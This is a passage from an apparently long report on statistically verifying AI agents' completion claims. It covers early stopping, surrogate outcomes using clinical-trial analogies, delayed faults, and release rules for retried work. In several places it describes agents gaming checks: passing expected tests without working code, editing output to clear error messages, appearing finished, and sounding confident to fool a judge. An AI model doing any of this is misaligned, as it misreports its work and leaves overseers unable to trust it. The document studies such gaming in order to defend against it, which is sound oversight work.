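Running the cheapest tasks first also worked poorly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never included the required mix of airline, retail and telecom work, and evaluators relying on it would sometimes have chosen the wrong agent. Huang's percentages describe past results and don't guarantee the same results for a new agent, so an evaluator who wants to stop a live study still needs a stopping boundary.

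### Predicting outcomes from unfinished runs

EarlyEval, a system by Shi and colleagues, saves money by stopping individual runs early. It trains two classifiers on other agents' past runs on the same benchmark, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and applies both after each step of a new run. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval stops the run and records the prediction as the outcome.

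On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early, judged about 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of the agents' steps. It changed the agents' measured success rates by 1.1 percentage points on average and barely altered their ranking.

This is riskier than stopping between tasks, because the record contains outcomes that nobody observed. The published rates imply that about 1.2% of all runs were recorded as successes but would have failed, and about 0.5% were recorded as failures but would have succeeded. These errors partly cancel, leaving the average success rate about 0.8 percentage points too high. Running more tasks would reduce random error but not this bias.

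Predictions of success are less reliable than predictions of failure. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, only 69% of success predictions were correct at the recommended setting, compared with 92% of failure predictions, when the classifiers had not been trained on runs using the agent's surrounding software. Success predictions could be even less accurate for a new agent that is unusually good at appearing finished, since the classifiers are trained partly on how earlier agents behaved.

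EarlyEval also can't measure what share of completion claims are false, because it may stop a run before the agent claims to be done. Shi and colleagues intend it for comparing versions during development and recommend complete runs for published scores. Developers who use it could stop only runs predicted to fail, but let a random sample of those finish to see how often the prediction is wrong.

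## When the true outcome arrives after the claim

An agent changes how a shop's program calculates refunds. The tests pass within minutes, and the agent reports that the task is complete. Three weeks later, an accountant notices that customers with a discount code have been refunded too much. When the agent made its claim, no one could have looked up a verified outcome.

Medical researchers face a similar delay when they test a drug meant to prevent fractures over five years. They can measure something earlier in place of the outcome, or they can plan how to decide while some results are pending.

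### Surrogate outcomes

A *surrogate outcome* is an early, easy-to-obtain measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition, quoted in *Informed decision-making*, which requires that a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition for this is that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help them predict the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome, and being correlated with that outcome isn't enough.

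The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing after heart attacks. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Nobody had verified that this prevented deaths, as the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes. CAST's investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991).

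Extra beats signaled danger, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also caused deaths in a way that the number of extra beats did not reflect. Disturbed heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

### A surrogate that ranks two agents wrongly

For an agent's code, Prentice's condition would require that changes that pass the tests be equally likely to work, whichever agent wrote them. In this invented example, two agents each make 100 changes:

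| | Passed the tests | Worked, of those that passed | Worked, of those that failed | Worked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 63 (70%) | 1 of 10 | 64 |
| Agent B | 80 | 72 (90%) | 2 of 20 | 74 |

For either agent, a change that passes its tests is more likely to work than one that fails. Across all 200 changes, 79% of those that passed worked, compared with 10% of those that failed, and the correlation between passing and working is 0.54. Yet agent A passes more tests than the other agent and produces fewer changes that work, so a team that chose between them by pass rate would choose the worse one. This pattern could arise if A has learned to do just enough to pass the tests it expects.

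### What it would take to validate passing tests

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a team can release a change to an AI product without a live experiment. The team would need early and late results from many past changes, and the early differences would have to predict the late ones. Clinical statisticians call this *trial-level surrogacy*. Schultzberg proves that trial-level surrogacy and Prentice's condition can each hold without the other. For instance, an early score might capture the whole effect of every change, even though a higher score raised sales after one change and lowered them after the next.

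To validate "tests pass" in this way, a team could compare successive versions of its coding agent. For each update, it would give the old and new versions similar tasks and record the differences in their pass rates and in how much of their work was still sound a month later. Each update supplies one data point, even if the agent completed thousands of tasks. The result would also apply only to similar updates, so a link between test results and later faults that held for small edits to the agent's instructions might not hold for a new model.

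Even a strong link between the early score and the late effect can leave most decisions open. In Schultzberg's main numerical example, differences in the early score explain 60% of the variation in the true late effects. If the team accepts a 5% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help and a 5% risk of dropping one that does, those figures imply that it can release a change only if the early score rises by at least 3.8 percentage points, and drop one only if the score falls by at least 3.9. About 90% of changes would fall between these limits and still need a live experiment. Measurement noise also makes the link look weaker in past data, where the early score would appear to explain only 24% of the variation.

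A model that judges the work can even rank two versions of an agent in the wrong order. Suppose the old version succeeds on 70% of tasks and the new one on 65%. The judge accepts all successful work, but it also accepts 10% of the old version's failures and 40% of the new version's, because the new version sounds more confident. The old version then scores 73% and the new one 79%. Testing on more tasks would make these scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

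Schultzberg applied the method to 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive and found the link between early and late effects so weak that every change would have needed a live experiment.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow software and found that, for most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Such a test may show that the fix broke nothing, but it can't show that the program became faster. Teams can screen for such tests by running each new test on the old code, where a test of the repair should fail.

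### Deciding with results still pending

Ordinary stopping boundaries assume that every case in the study has a result. But a trial's monitoring board may have to decide whether to stop while many patients' results are still pending. When the board of the ASCLEPIOS stroke trial recommended closing recruitment, 140 patients had results and another 89 had incomplete records.

In *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, Hampson and Jennison (2013) consider a trial that stops because its *Z* of 2.4 is above the boundary of 2.3. The pending results then bring *Z* down to 2.1, and it is unclear whether the researchers may still claim success. Hampson and Jennison propose separate boundaries for stopping recruitment and for judging the treatment. If the known results cross the recruitment boundary, the trial enrols nobody else, waits for every pending result and then tests all the data against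 a decision threshold set in advance.

Suppose that in the earlier evaluation of up to 320 claims, each outcome takes two weeks to arrive. The error limit is the same, but the evaluators now plan a single interim look, when they have 140 outcomes. By then the agent has already made 200 claims, so 60 are unresolved. Their rule is:

- If at most 5 of the 140 are false, give the agent no new tasks, wait for the other 60, and pass the agent if at most 10 of all 200 are false.
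- Otherwise, continue to 320 claims and pass the agent if at most 21 are false.

An agent with exactly 10% false claims would pass under this rule about 2.1% of the time. Here is one way the evaluation could go:

| | Claims | False | Share | p-value against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the look | 140 | 5 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Arriving during the wait | 60 | 8 | 13.3% | |
| All claims | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 5.7% |

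Evaluators who treated the 140 outcomes as the whole sample would have passed the agent. After the wait, it fails because its 13 false claims exceed the limit of 10. If an agent has exactly 5 false claims at the look, the pending outcomes reverse the promising result 56% of the time when its true share of false claims is 10%, but only 8% of the time when that share is 5%. Waiting therefore mostly stops agents that should fail.

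Delay also makes stopping early less worthwhile, because the pending cases have already used resources. Hampson and Jennison find that the saving in sample size falls by about half when the delay is a quarter of the time needed to recruit the full sample. They can recover some of the loss by using an early measurement to help predict the pending results, while still basing the conclusion on the final outcome. Evaluators could likewise use test results to help predict the true outcome, which is safer than treating them as the outcome.

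*Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* (Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues, 2024) compares these designs with ordinary ones. It finds only small overall gains, so it suggests choosing mainly on practical grounds. Those differ a little for agents, because Hampson and Jennison do not allow recruitment to restart, whereas giving an agent more tasks is easy. Evaluators who want to be able to restart must include that option when they calculate the limits.

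### Why early failure rates are too low

Some outcomes have no fixed arrival date. A fault in a program may appear tomorrow, next month or never, so a recent change with no known faults may not have had time to fail. Counting it as a success makes the estimated failure rate too low. Counting only the changes with a known result makes it too high, because a fault can be recorded on the first day but "no fault within 30 days" can't be recorded until day 30.

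Suppose 4% of changes develop a fault within a week and 8% within 30 days. A team has followed 200 changes for 30 days and another 200 for only a week. It has found 16 faults in the older group and 8 in the newer one, or 24 in 400 changes. The apparent failure rate is 6%, although the true 30-day rate is 8%.

The *Kaplan–Meier method* corrects this by counting each change only for the time the team has followed it. All 400 changes count towards the first week, and 384 of them (96%) get through it without a fault. Only the older group counts towards the rest of the month. It starts that period with 192 sound changes, of which 184 (95.8%) remain sound. Multiplying 96% by 95.8% gives the correct 30-day success rate, 92%.

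The method assumes that newer changes will fail at the same rate as older ones did. That assumption is doubtful if the agent received a new model in between. The team should then estimate a separate curve for each version and compare them at the same age. Otherwise the new version will look better just because its changes have had less time to fail.

People also take time to report faults. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cutoff date, after which new events don't count, from the later date when the data are ready to analyse. In its example, hospitals and the trial's sponsor need six weeks after the cutoff to enter and clean the data. A software team could count faults that occur by the end of March but wait until mid-April to calculate the rate.

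### What happens to agents' changes after merging

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later repairs to 4,505 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. Within 30 days, 22.9% were followed by a bug fix that touched at least one of the same files. People and a model judge then checked whether each fix repaired something the original change had introduced. They confirmed this for 4.5% of the agents' pull requests, so counting every later bug fix would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

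In projects with both human and agent work, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans', with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The rates are minimums, because the search missed slower fixes, fixes in other files and fixes that developers had labelled as something else.

Information available at the time of merging was little help in predicting which changes would need fixing. Across all projects, changes with and without a later fix had similar numbers of commits (saved steps in the work) and similar amounts of rework. Within a project, however, a change with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of a later fix, so a high number of commits for that project may be a reason to watch a change for longer.

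Reverts, in which developers undo a change completely, are easier to count but less informative. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of reverts fell even though each developer was undoing more work.

Growth in the number of merged changes can lower the measured revert rate even if the work is no better. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always a month after merging them. If they merge 1,000 changes in one month and 1,500 in the next, the second month has 20 reverts, or 1.3% of that month's changes. Counting each revert in the month when the original change was merged would give the correct 2%.

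A revert also happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes also miss service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They counted a fix only if the same author made it in the same repository within two weeks. They had no data on which files changed, so they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the earlier work.

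Other researchers measure how long agents' code stays unmodified, and they disagree about whether it lasts longer than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show that the answer can depend on the method of analysis. They analysed the same 854,139 lines of human and agent code in many ways. Developers modified the agent Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when it accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. Code from agents that work under closer human direction, mostly GitHub's Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code.

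The survival of code is itself only a surrogate for its quality. Developers may rewrite a good line to add a feature, and a faulty line can survive for years in a part of the program that nobody uses.

### Claimed, checked and confirmed

The single label "done" doesn't show how much anyone knows about a piece of work. Overseers can instead give the work one of three statuses and decide which actions to allow at each status based on how easily they could undo them.

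| Status | Meaning | If the action is easy to undo | If the action is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | The agent says the task is complete | Try the work in a test environment | Don't act |
| Checked | The work has passed checks with known error rates | Release it to a few users and watch for faults | Prepare the action, but keep the old version or hold the payment |
| Confirmed | The required outcome has occurred, or the follow-up period has ended without a fault | Release it to everyone | Go ahead, for example by deleting the old data |

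A refund is claimed when the agent says it has sent the money, checked when the company's system lists the payment as processed, and confirmed when the money reaches the customer's account. Once the refund is checked, the company can tell the customer that the money is on its way. It should keep the case open until the refund is confirmed, in case the bank rejects the transfer.

A rough calculation can help a team decide whether to release a change with the middle status, which has been checked but not confirmed. Suppose 5% of checked changes are faulty. If a fault costs $200 to undo, including the harm done before anyone notices, releasing a checked change costs $10 on average, which is worth paying if waiting for confirmation would cost $50. If a fault would instead destroy records worth $20,000, the average cost is $1,000, and the team should wait. An action counts as easy to undo only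 if somebody would notice the fault in time.

Some outcomes can't occur until the overseer acts. Nobody can confirm that 10,000 customers find an email clear until they receive it, and a change that nobody runs will show no faults however long the team waits. The overseer can act on a small scale first, perhaps by sending the email to 100 customers.

The follow-up period should also depend on how often the work is used. Thirty days may be enough for a payment page that thousands of people visit, but a change to a quarterly tax report remains untested until the report next runs. If a fault appears after confirmation, the team should revoke the work's confirmed status and add the fault to the agent's record. Work that relied on the faulty change may need checking again, so teams should limit how much they build on work that has been checked but not yet confirmed.

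## Rules for releasing a single piece of work after repeated attempts

An evaluation can measure how often an agent's completion claims are false, but an overseer still has to decide whether to release each piece of work. The decision is harder when the agent can revise and resubmit rejected work, because a check that rarely errs on one attempt can easily err at least once over twenty attempts.

### Retrying until a check passes

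Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, perhaps because a file it needs no longer exists, and the check wrongly accepts 5% of unfinished work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the check accepts at least one of *m* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵐ:

| Attempts | Chance that the check accepts unfinished work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The 64% for 20 attempts is far above the 25% for 20 looks at a clinical trial because each new attempt is a fresh chance for the check to be wrong.

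Attempts are only roughly independent. An agent that resubmits the same program to the same tests will get the same verdict, so those retries add no risk. However, an agent that edits its work to remove the error messages it reads may get past the check in fewer attempts than the table shows.

A false acceptance rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is known. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an earlier proof about the reliability of agent harnesses allows retries but leaves them out of its error bound. The results for their repaired gates are consistent with a false acceptance rate as high as 1.8%. At that rate, five independent attempts would have a 9% chance of getting unfinished work accepted. At the 23.3% rate they measured on new kinds of defect, the chance would be 73%.

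When the agent has some chance of success, the result depends on how large that chance is. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that if independent attempts continue until one is accepted, the probability that the accepted work is wrong is *b*/*s*. Here *b* is the chance that a single attempt is both wrong and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the check accepts 95% of finished work and 5% of unfinished work, the formula gives:

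| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average attempts until acceptance | Chance that the accepted work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 7 | 32% |
| 1% | 17 | 84% |
| 0% | 20 | 100% |

A long series of rejections is therefore a reason to be wary of whatever the check finally accepts, because the rejections suggest that the task belongs in one of the lower rows.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that repeated independent checks of the same answer reduce the error rate, and that this result doesn't extend to generating new answers until one passes. Requiring two independent checks to both accept the work lowers the 32% in the table to 2.4%. But if the 5% consists of a few wrong programs that pass the check every time, running the same check again changes nothing. Model judges also tend to repeat their mistakes.

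### When more attempts do harm

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how far retrying can improve a weak model on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the check and larger hidden test suites to establish whether a program really worked.

Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the hidden ones. This limits what retrying can achieve. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can't match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, however many programs it writes. Most of the difference between models came from problems whose tests were poor. The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family, are now old, but the same kind of limit applies to any agent whose check can accept wrong work.

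Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct release a value of 1 and each wrong release a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For some weak models it was zero when the penalty was high, meaning it was better not to use the model.

A small example shows why the best number is limited. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success per attempt on 70 tasks and no chance on another 30. The check has the same error rates as before, and a wrong release costs four times what a correct one is worth. On average, the results are:

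| Maximum attempts per task | Correct releases | Wrong releases | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 7.3 | 28.8 |
| 10 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 66.5 | 22.7 | −24.5 |

With three attempts per task, the agent finishes most of the tasks it can do. After that, it spends most of its attempts on tasks it cannot do, where any acceptance is false.

### What carries over from clinical trials

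Group-sequential boundaries don't fit this problem because they assume that each look adds independent data about the same treatment. When an agent revises a program, the earlier test results describe the old version. The agent has also seen those results and may have fitted the new version to the check. There is no natural information fraction either, since ten attempts out of a permitted twenty don't supply half of the evidence about the eleventh.

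Dividing alpha among the attempts, as in a sequential trial, does work here. By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one false acceptance is no more than the sum of the chances on each attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. To keep the total within 5% over 20 attempts, an overseer can use a check that accepts unfinished work at most 0.25% of the time on each attempt. The overseer can also divide alpha unequally, allowing 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second and half as much each time after that. This keeps the total below 5% for any number of attempts, but the check must get stricter each time.

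It is difficult to know whether the check meets these limits. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) stresses that each limit must hold given everything that happened earlier in the run, which is stricter than requiring a good average on a fixed set of examples. A check might accept 0.25% of unfinished first drafts but 10% of unfinished programs that an agent has revised 15 times against the check's error messages. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 examples of unfinished work, even if the check accepts none of them, and those examples should come from the same kind of repeated revision.

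A simpler precaution is to separate the checks used to guide the agent from the check used to decide on release. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, then submit the work once to tests it has never seen. If the overseer lets it revise and resubmit after a rejection, the second submission uses up part of the alpha, and the overseer should reveal as little as possible about what failed.

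An e-process, a running bet whose error guarantee holds whenever one stops, can also apply here, but its null hypothesis must stay the same while the evidence accumulates. The hypothesis can't be "this program is wrong", because the program changes with each attempt, but it could be about the task, which stays the same.

### Comparing an attempt with past failures

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, test the null hypothesis that a task is infeasible, meaning that this agent and check together can't produce a reliable solution to it. Some attempts at an infeasible task may still score well. Their method adds a release rule to an existing agent and check without changing either, and works as follows:

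1. Before deployment, run the agent on sample tasks and use a stronger check to find its wrong answers. Keep the wrong answers that scored highest on the ordinary check. Their scores form the pool.
2. After each new attempt, count how many pool scores are at least as high as the new score. Add 1 to this count and divide by the size of the pool plus 1. The result is a p-value.
3. Convert the p-value into a multiplier, which is above 1 for small p-values and below 1 for large ones. The conversion must give an average of at most 1 if every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
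4. Start with evidence of 1 and multiply it by the new number after each attempt. Release the current work when the evidence reaches 1/alpha. If it doesn't get there within the permitted attempts, release nothing.

The pool contains only strong failures because weak ones would make any decent score look impressive. In Cho and Sun's experiment, the pool held 170 scores from wrong programs, 24 of which had passed all 30 visible tests. A new program that passes all 30 therefore gets a p-value of (1 + 24)/(170 + 1), or 0.146, which is weak evidence because so many wrong programs did equally well.

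A p-value of 0.146 multiplies the evidence by about 1.56. The evidence must reach 10 when alpha is 10%, which takes six perfect scores in a row, or 20 when alpha is 5%, which takes seven. A program that passes 26 of the 30 tests multiplies the evidence by 0.95, reducing it slightly.

If each multiplier averages at most 1 on infeasible tasks, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever releasing work on such a task to alpha. This assumes that on an infeasible task, whatever has happened so far, the next attempt's score is no more likely to be high than a score drawn at random from the pool.

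### Results on short programs

Cho and Sun tested the method on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, made ten attempts at each problem. The release rule used the results of 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Of the 178 problems set aside for the final evaluation, 30 counted as infeasible because none of the ten attempts was correct.

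| Rule | Released on infeasible tasks | Released on feasible tasks | Wrong, among releases on feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the model is confident | 77% | 78% | 12% |
| Stop when a high score is stable | 23% | 93% | 3% |
| Stop at the first p-value below 0.20 | 7% | 99% | 3% |
| Cho and Sun, alpha 20% | 3% | 80% | 0% |
| Cho and Sun, alpha 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Cho and Sun, alpha 5% | 0% | 74% | 1% |

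The rule based on a single p-value never releases anything when alpha is 10% or lower, because even a perfect score gives a p-value of 0.146. Accumulating evidence across attempts avoids this problem but takes longer. With alpha at 10%, releases on feasible tasks came after an average of 6.3 attempts.

The method made no false releases in 30 infeasible tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm a limit of 5%, since the true rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The method also needs a reasonably detailed score. With 10 visible tests instead of 30, it released nothing at an alpha of 10% or below.

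One of the infeasible problems, checking whether the words in a list follow a given pattern, exposes a weakness in the method. All ten attempts were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each score multiplied the evidence by 1.185, and after ten attempts it had reached 5.5. Cho and Sun present this as a success, because the threshold was 10 and the method released nothing. But four more identical scores would have taken the evidence past 10, so the limit of ten attempts prevented a false release.

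The problem is the assumption about the pool. About 21% of the pool's scores were at least 29 out of 30, but an agent stuck on one wrong idea will score that high nearly every time. Counting identical programs only once would help with the simplest cases, but not if the agent kept writing the same misunderstanding in different code.

Cho and Sun calculate how smaller departures from the assumption weaken the guarantee. Suppose a single attempt can at most double the evidence, and the actual distribution of p-values differs from the assumed one by up to 5 percentage points. Over ten attempts, the limit on false releases rises from 5% to 13%. It keeps rising with more attempts, so even this anytime-valid method needs a maximum number of attempts.

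### How much released work is wrong

Alpha limits releases on infeasible tasks, but the person receiving the work wants to know how much of it is wrong. Let π be the share of tasks that are infeasible, *q* the share of feasible tasks on which the rule releases something, and *e* the share of those releases that are wrong. Cho and Sun prove that

wrong share of released work ≤ *e* + (1 − *e*)πα / [πα + (1 − π)*q*].

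Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible. The rule releases work on 560 of the 700 feasible tasks (80%), and 28 of those releases (5%) are wrong. With alpha at 5%, it also releases work on at most 15 infeasible tasks. At most 43 of 575 releases, or 7.5%, are therefore wrong.

If the agent simply retries up to 20 times against the check with 5% false acceptance, it has a 64% chance of releasing work on an infeasible task. If the other figures stay the same, 192 infeasible tasks end in a release, and 220 of 752 releases (29%) are wrong.

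Lowering alpha can't bring the wrong share below the 5% that comes from feasible tasks. On those tasks, the evidence shows that the agent can probably succeed, but the released attempt may still be wrong. In one of Cho and Sun's examples, correct and incorrect programs alternated. The evidence was 7.5 after the seventh attempt (correct), 8.9 after the eighth (wrong), and 13.8 after the ninth (correct). With alpha at 10%, the rule released the ninth program, but at 12% the threshold would have been 8.3 and the rule would have released the incorrect eighth program.

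### Rules that protect good runs

E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, also uses sequential evidence about one run. By default, its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, so alpha limits false alarms, in which the system flags a run that would have succeeded. This is useful for saving money by stopping runs that are likely to fail, but it doesn't limit false acceptance.

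After each step, a verifier, such as a second model, scores the run so far. A classifier trained on past runs then estimates the chance of success from all the scores so far. E-valuator compares this estimate with the usual success rate. If 60% of runs normally succeed and the classifier estimates a 20% chance for this one, the evidence of failure is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, meaning these scores are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

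E-valuator sets its threshold from data because the classifier only estimates those ratios. If they were exact, the system could flag a run when the evidence reached 1/alpha. Instead, it takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest evidence of failure each one reached, and chooses a threshold that few of them crossed. With a chosen level of confidence, at most a share alpha of future successful runs will cross it. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs.

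Even accurate probabilities from a verifier don't provide this protection by themselves. Sadhuka and colleagues describe a verifier that correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. In 100,000 runs, the first group contains 495 successes and the second contains 500. A rule that rejects every run with less than a 1% chance would therefore stop about half of the successful runs.

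On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones, with alpha, the limit on the share of successful runs flagged, set at 40%. Using the verifier's raw scores caught more failures (84%) but flagged 60% of successful runs, well above the limit. On a set of mathematics problems, early stopping used 84% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, because it also ended some runs that would have succeeded.

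An overseer who released every unflagged HotpotQA answer would accept 22% of the failing runs. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the run will fail and the overseer accepts the run only after strong evidence of success. Alpha then limits how often the overseer accepts failing runs, and setting the threshold requires labelled failures instead of labelled successes. Their experiments cover only the default version, so they don't show how many good runs the swapped version would accept.

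Swapping the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem of retries, because the limit applies to one run. If the agent starts again whenever the system refuses its work, the overseer still has to divide alpha among the runs. With 20 runs and an overall limit of 5%, the overseer needs at least about 1,200 labelled failures.

The early-abort system by Ruan and colleagues also limits how many successful runs it stops, and this limit must cover the whole run. If two checkpoints each let 98% of successful runs continue, together they let 98% through when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. Measuring each checkpoint separately can't show how much they overlap, so Ruan and colleagues fix the whole series of checkpoints and test it on new runs. Certifying that at least 99% of successful runs survive requires 299 successful runs, none of them stopped.

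### Repairs that break sound work

The calculations so far treat a new attempt as another chance to succeed. But an agent may revise work that was already correct and break it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe such a loop with four error rates:

- the chance that the check accepts wrong work;
- the chance that the check rejects correct work;
- the chance *r* that a repair makes wrong work correct;
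- the chance *d* that a repair makes correct work wrong.

Their method, VRR-Stop, collects several votes from the check on the current work and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability *b* that the work is correct. One more repair changes that probability by (1 − *b*)*r* − *bd* on average, so the loop should stop when *b* reaches *r*/(*r* + *d*). Wu and colleagues write this threshold as α/(α + β), where α is the repair rate, not the alpha that limits false acceptance.

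In one experiment with school-level mathematics problems, repairs fixed 42% of wrong answers and broke only 2% of correct ones. Further repair was therefore worthwhile if the answer had less than a 95% chance of being correct. In another experiment, the researchers gave the repairing model a corrupted copy of the problem. Repairs then fixed 32% of wrong answers and broke 79% of correct ones, and the threshold fell to 29%.

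Errors in checking and repair combined on one of the problems with a corrupted copy. The agent correctly calculated a charge of $75, based on a fee for every 10 minutes, but revised it because only four of eight votes accepted it. The repairing model's copy said 17 minutes, and its new answer was $40. Six of the eight votes accepted this answer, even though the check used the original problem. At the error rates measured in that experiment, an answer accepted by four of eight votes has a 27% chance of being correct, just below the 29% threshold, so a rule based on those rates would also have led to the harmful repair.

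The pass rate of a whole group of tasks can also rise while fewer answers are correct. This can happen when repairs make wrong answers fit the check better, so that it accepts more of them, as with the judge that scored the worse version of an agent higher. If the check's error rates stay constant and it accepts correct work more often than wrong work, this can happen only by chance. VRR-Stop assumes constant error rates, so it can miss this kind of decline in correct answers.

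The experiments measured the share of final answers that were correct:

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal repairs | 74% | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted problem | 70% | 12% | 72% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrupted problem | 80% | 6% | 22% | 79% |

In the second row, VRR-Stop did 60.6 percentage points better than five automatic repairs. Much of that gap comes from how harmful the researchers had made the repairs. VRR-Stop's advantage over making no repairs was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

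In the third row, the check barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. VRR-Stop estimated that the check rejected 8% of correct answers, but the true figure was 61%. It therefore treated many of these rejections as evidence of error and kept sending correct answers for repair. VRR-Guard, a fallback for such cases that doesn't estimate the error rates, keeps the original answer unless a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. This prevented the collapse but gave up some of the benefit when repairs were useful.

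Both versions always return an answer, even when it is probably wrong, so neither limits false acceptance. An overseer still needs a separate rule for deciding whether to release the answer.

In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) apply sequential evidence to systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Their null hypothesis is that further updates still bring a worthwhile improvement. When the evidence against it is strong enough, the system stops and returns a version from before the improvement ended. On one question-answering benchmark, it stopped after 4 rounds instead of 40 and used 92% fewer tokens, with about the same accuracy on new questions. Stopping early can prevent late updates that merely exploit the validation questions, but it doesn't show that the returned version is good enough to release.

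### Guarantees, labels and changing agents

| Rule | What it limits | Labels needed | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha divided among attempts | False acceptance of unfinished work over all attempts | Many unfinished results from repeated revision | Later attempts become better at passing the check |
| Cho and Sun | Releases on infeasible tasks | Wrong answers, confirmed by a stronger check | The agent's failures score higher than the pool, or it repeats one high-scoring mistake |
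| E-valuator, default | Flags on successful runs | Successes for the threshold, and both kinds of run for the classifier | New successes look different from old ones |
| E-valuator, swapped | Acceptance of failing runs | Failures for the threshold, and both kinds of run for the classifier | New failures look more convincing than old ones |
| VRR-Stop | Nothing directly; it stops when another repair would probably do harm | Up to 300 pairs of answers before and after repair, plus repeated votes | The check is nearly uninformative, or its error rates change |

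An overseer whose main concern is false acceptance should use one of the first two rules or the swapped version of E-valuator. The overseer can also use VRR-Stop to decide when the agent should stop revising. VRR-Stop can't estimate the error rates of ordinary software tests from repeated votes, because these tests give the same verdict every time, so the rates have to come from labelled examples. None of these statistics are necessary for requirements that a fixed gate can verify exactly, such as whether a total follows from the recorded data.

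A new agent can invalidate any of the calibrations. Suppose an overseer builds Cho and Sun's pool from an old model whose wrong programs usually fail several tests, then switches to a model whose wrong programs usually fail only one test. The new model's mistakes will look like strong evidence of success. Cho and Sun's remedy is to rebuild the pool. Wu and colleagues warn against reusing VRR-Stop's estimates with a new model family, check or repair prompt.

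A change in the mix of tasks can do harm even if alpha remains correct. In the example with 1,000 tasks, doubling the share of infeasible ones from 30% to 60% raises the limit on wrong releases from 7.5% to 13%, although the rule still releases work on only 5% of the infeasible tasks. Harder tasks may also fail in different ways, and then the 5% may not hold either. Until new labels are available, the overseer can allow fewer attempts and have a person review work that needed many.

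## Auditing completion claims in deployment

A company may use an agent for years with no planned final analysis to settle how reliable it is. The overseer has to decide which completion claims to check before acting on them. Some claims will go unchecked and some checks will be wrong, so the overseer also needs to audit a sample of accepted claims to estimate how many were false.

### When a check is worth its cost

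Let *p* be the share of claims that are false, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *C* the cost of a check that always finds the truth. Checking pays when

*pL* > *C*.

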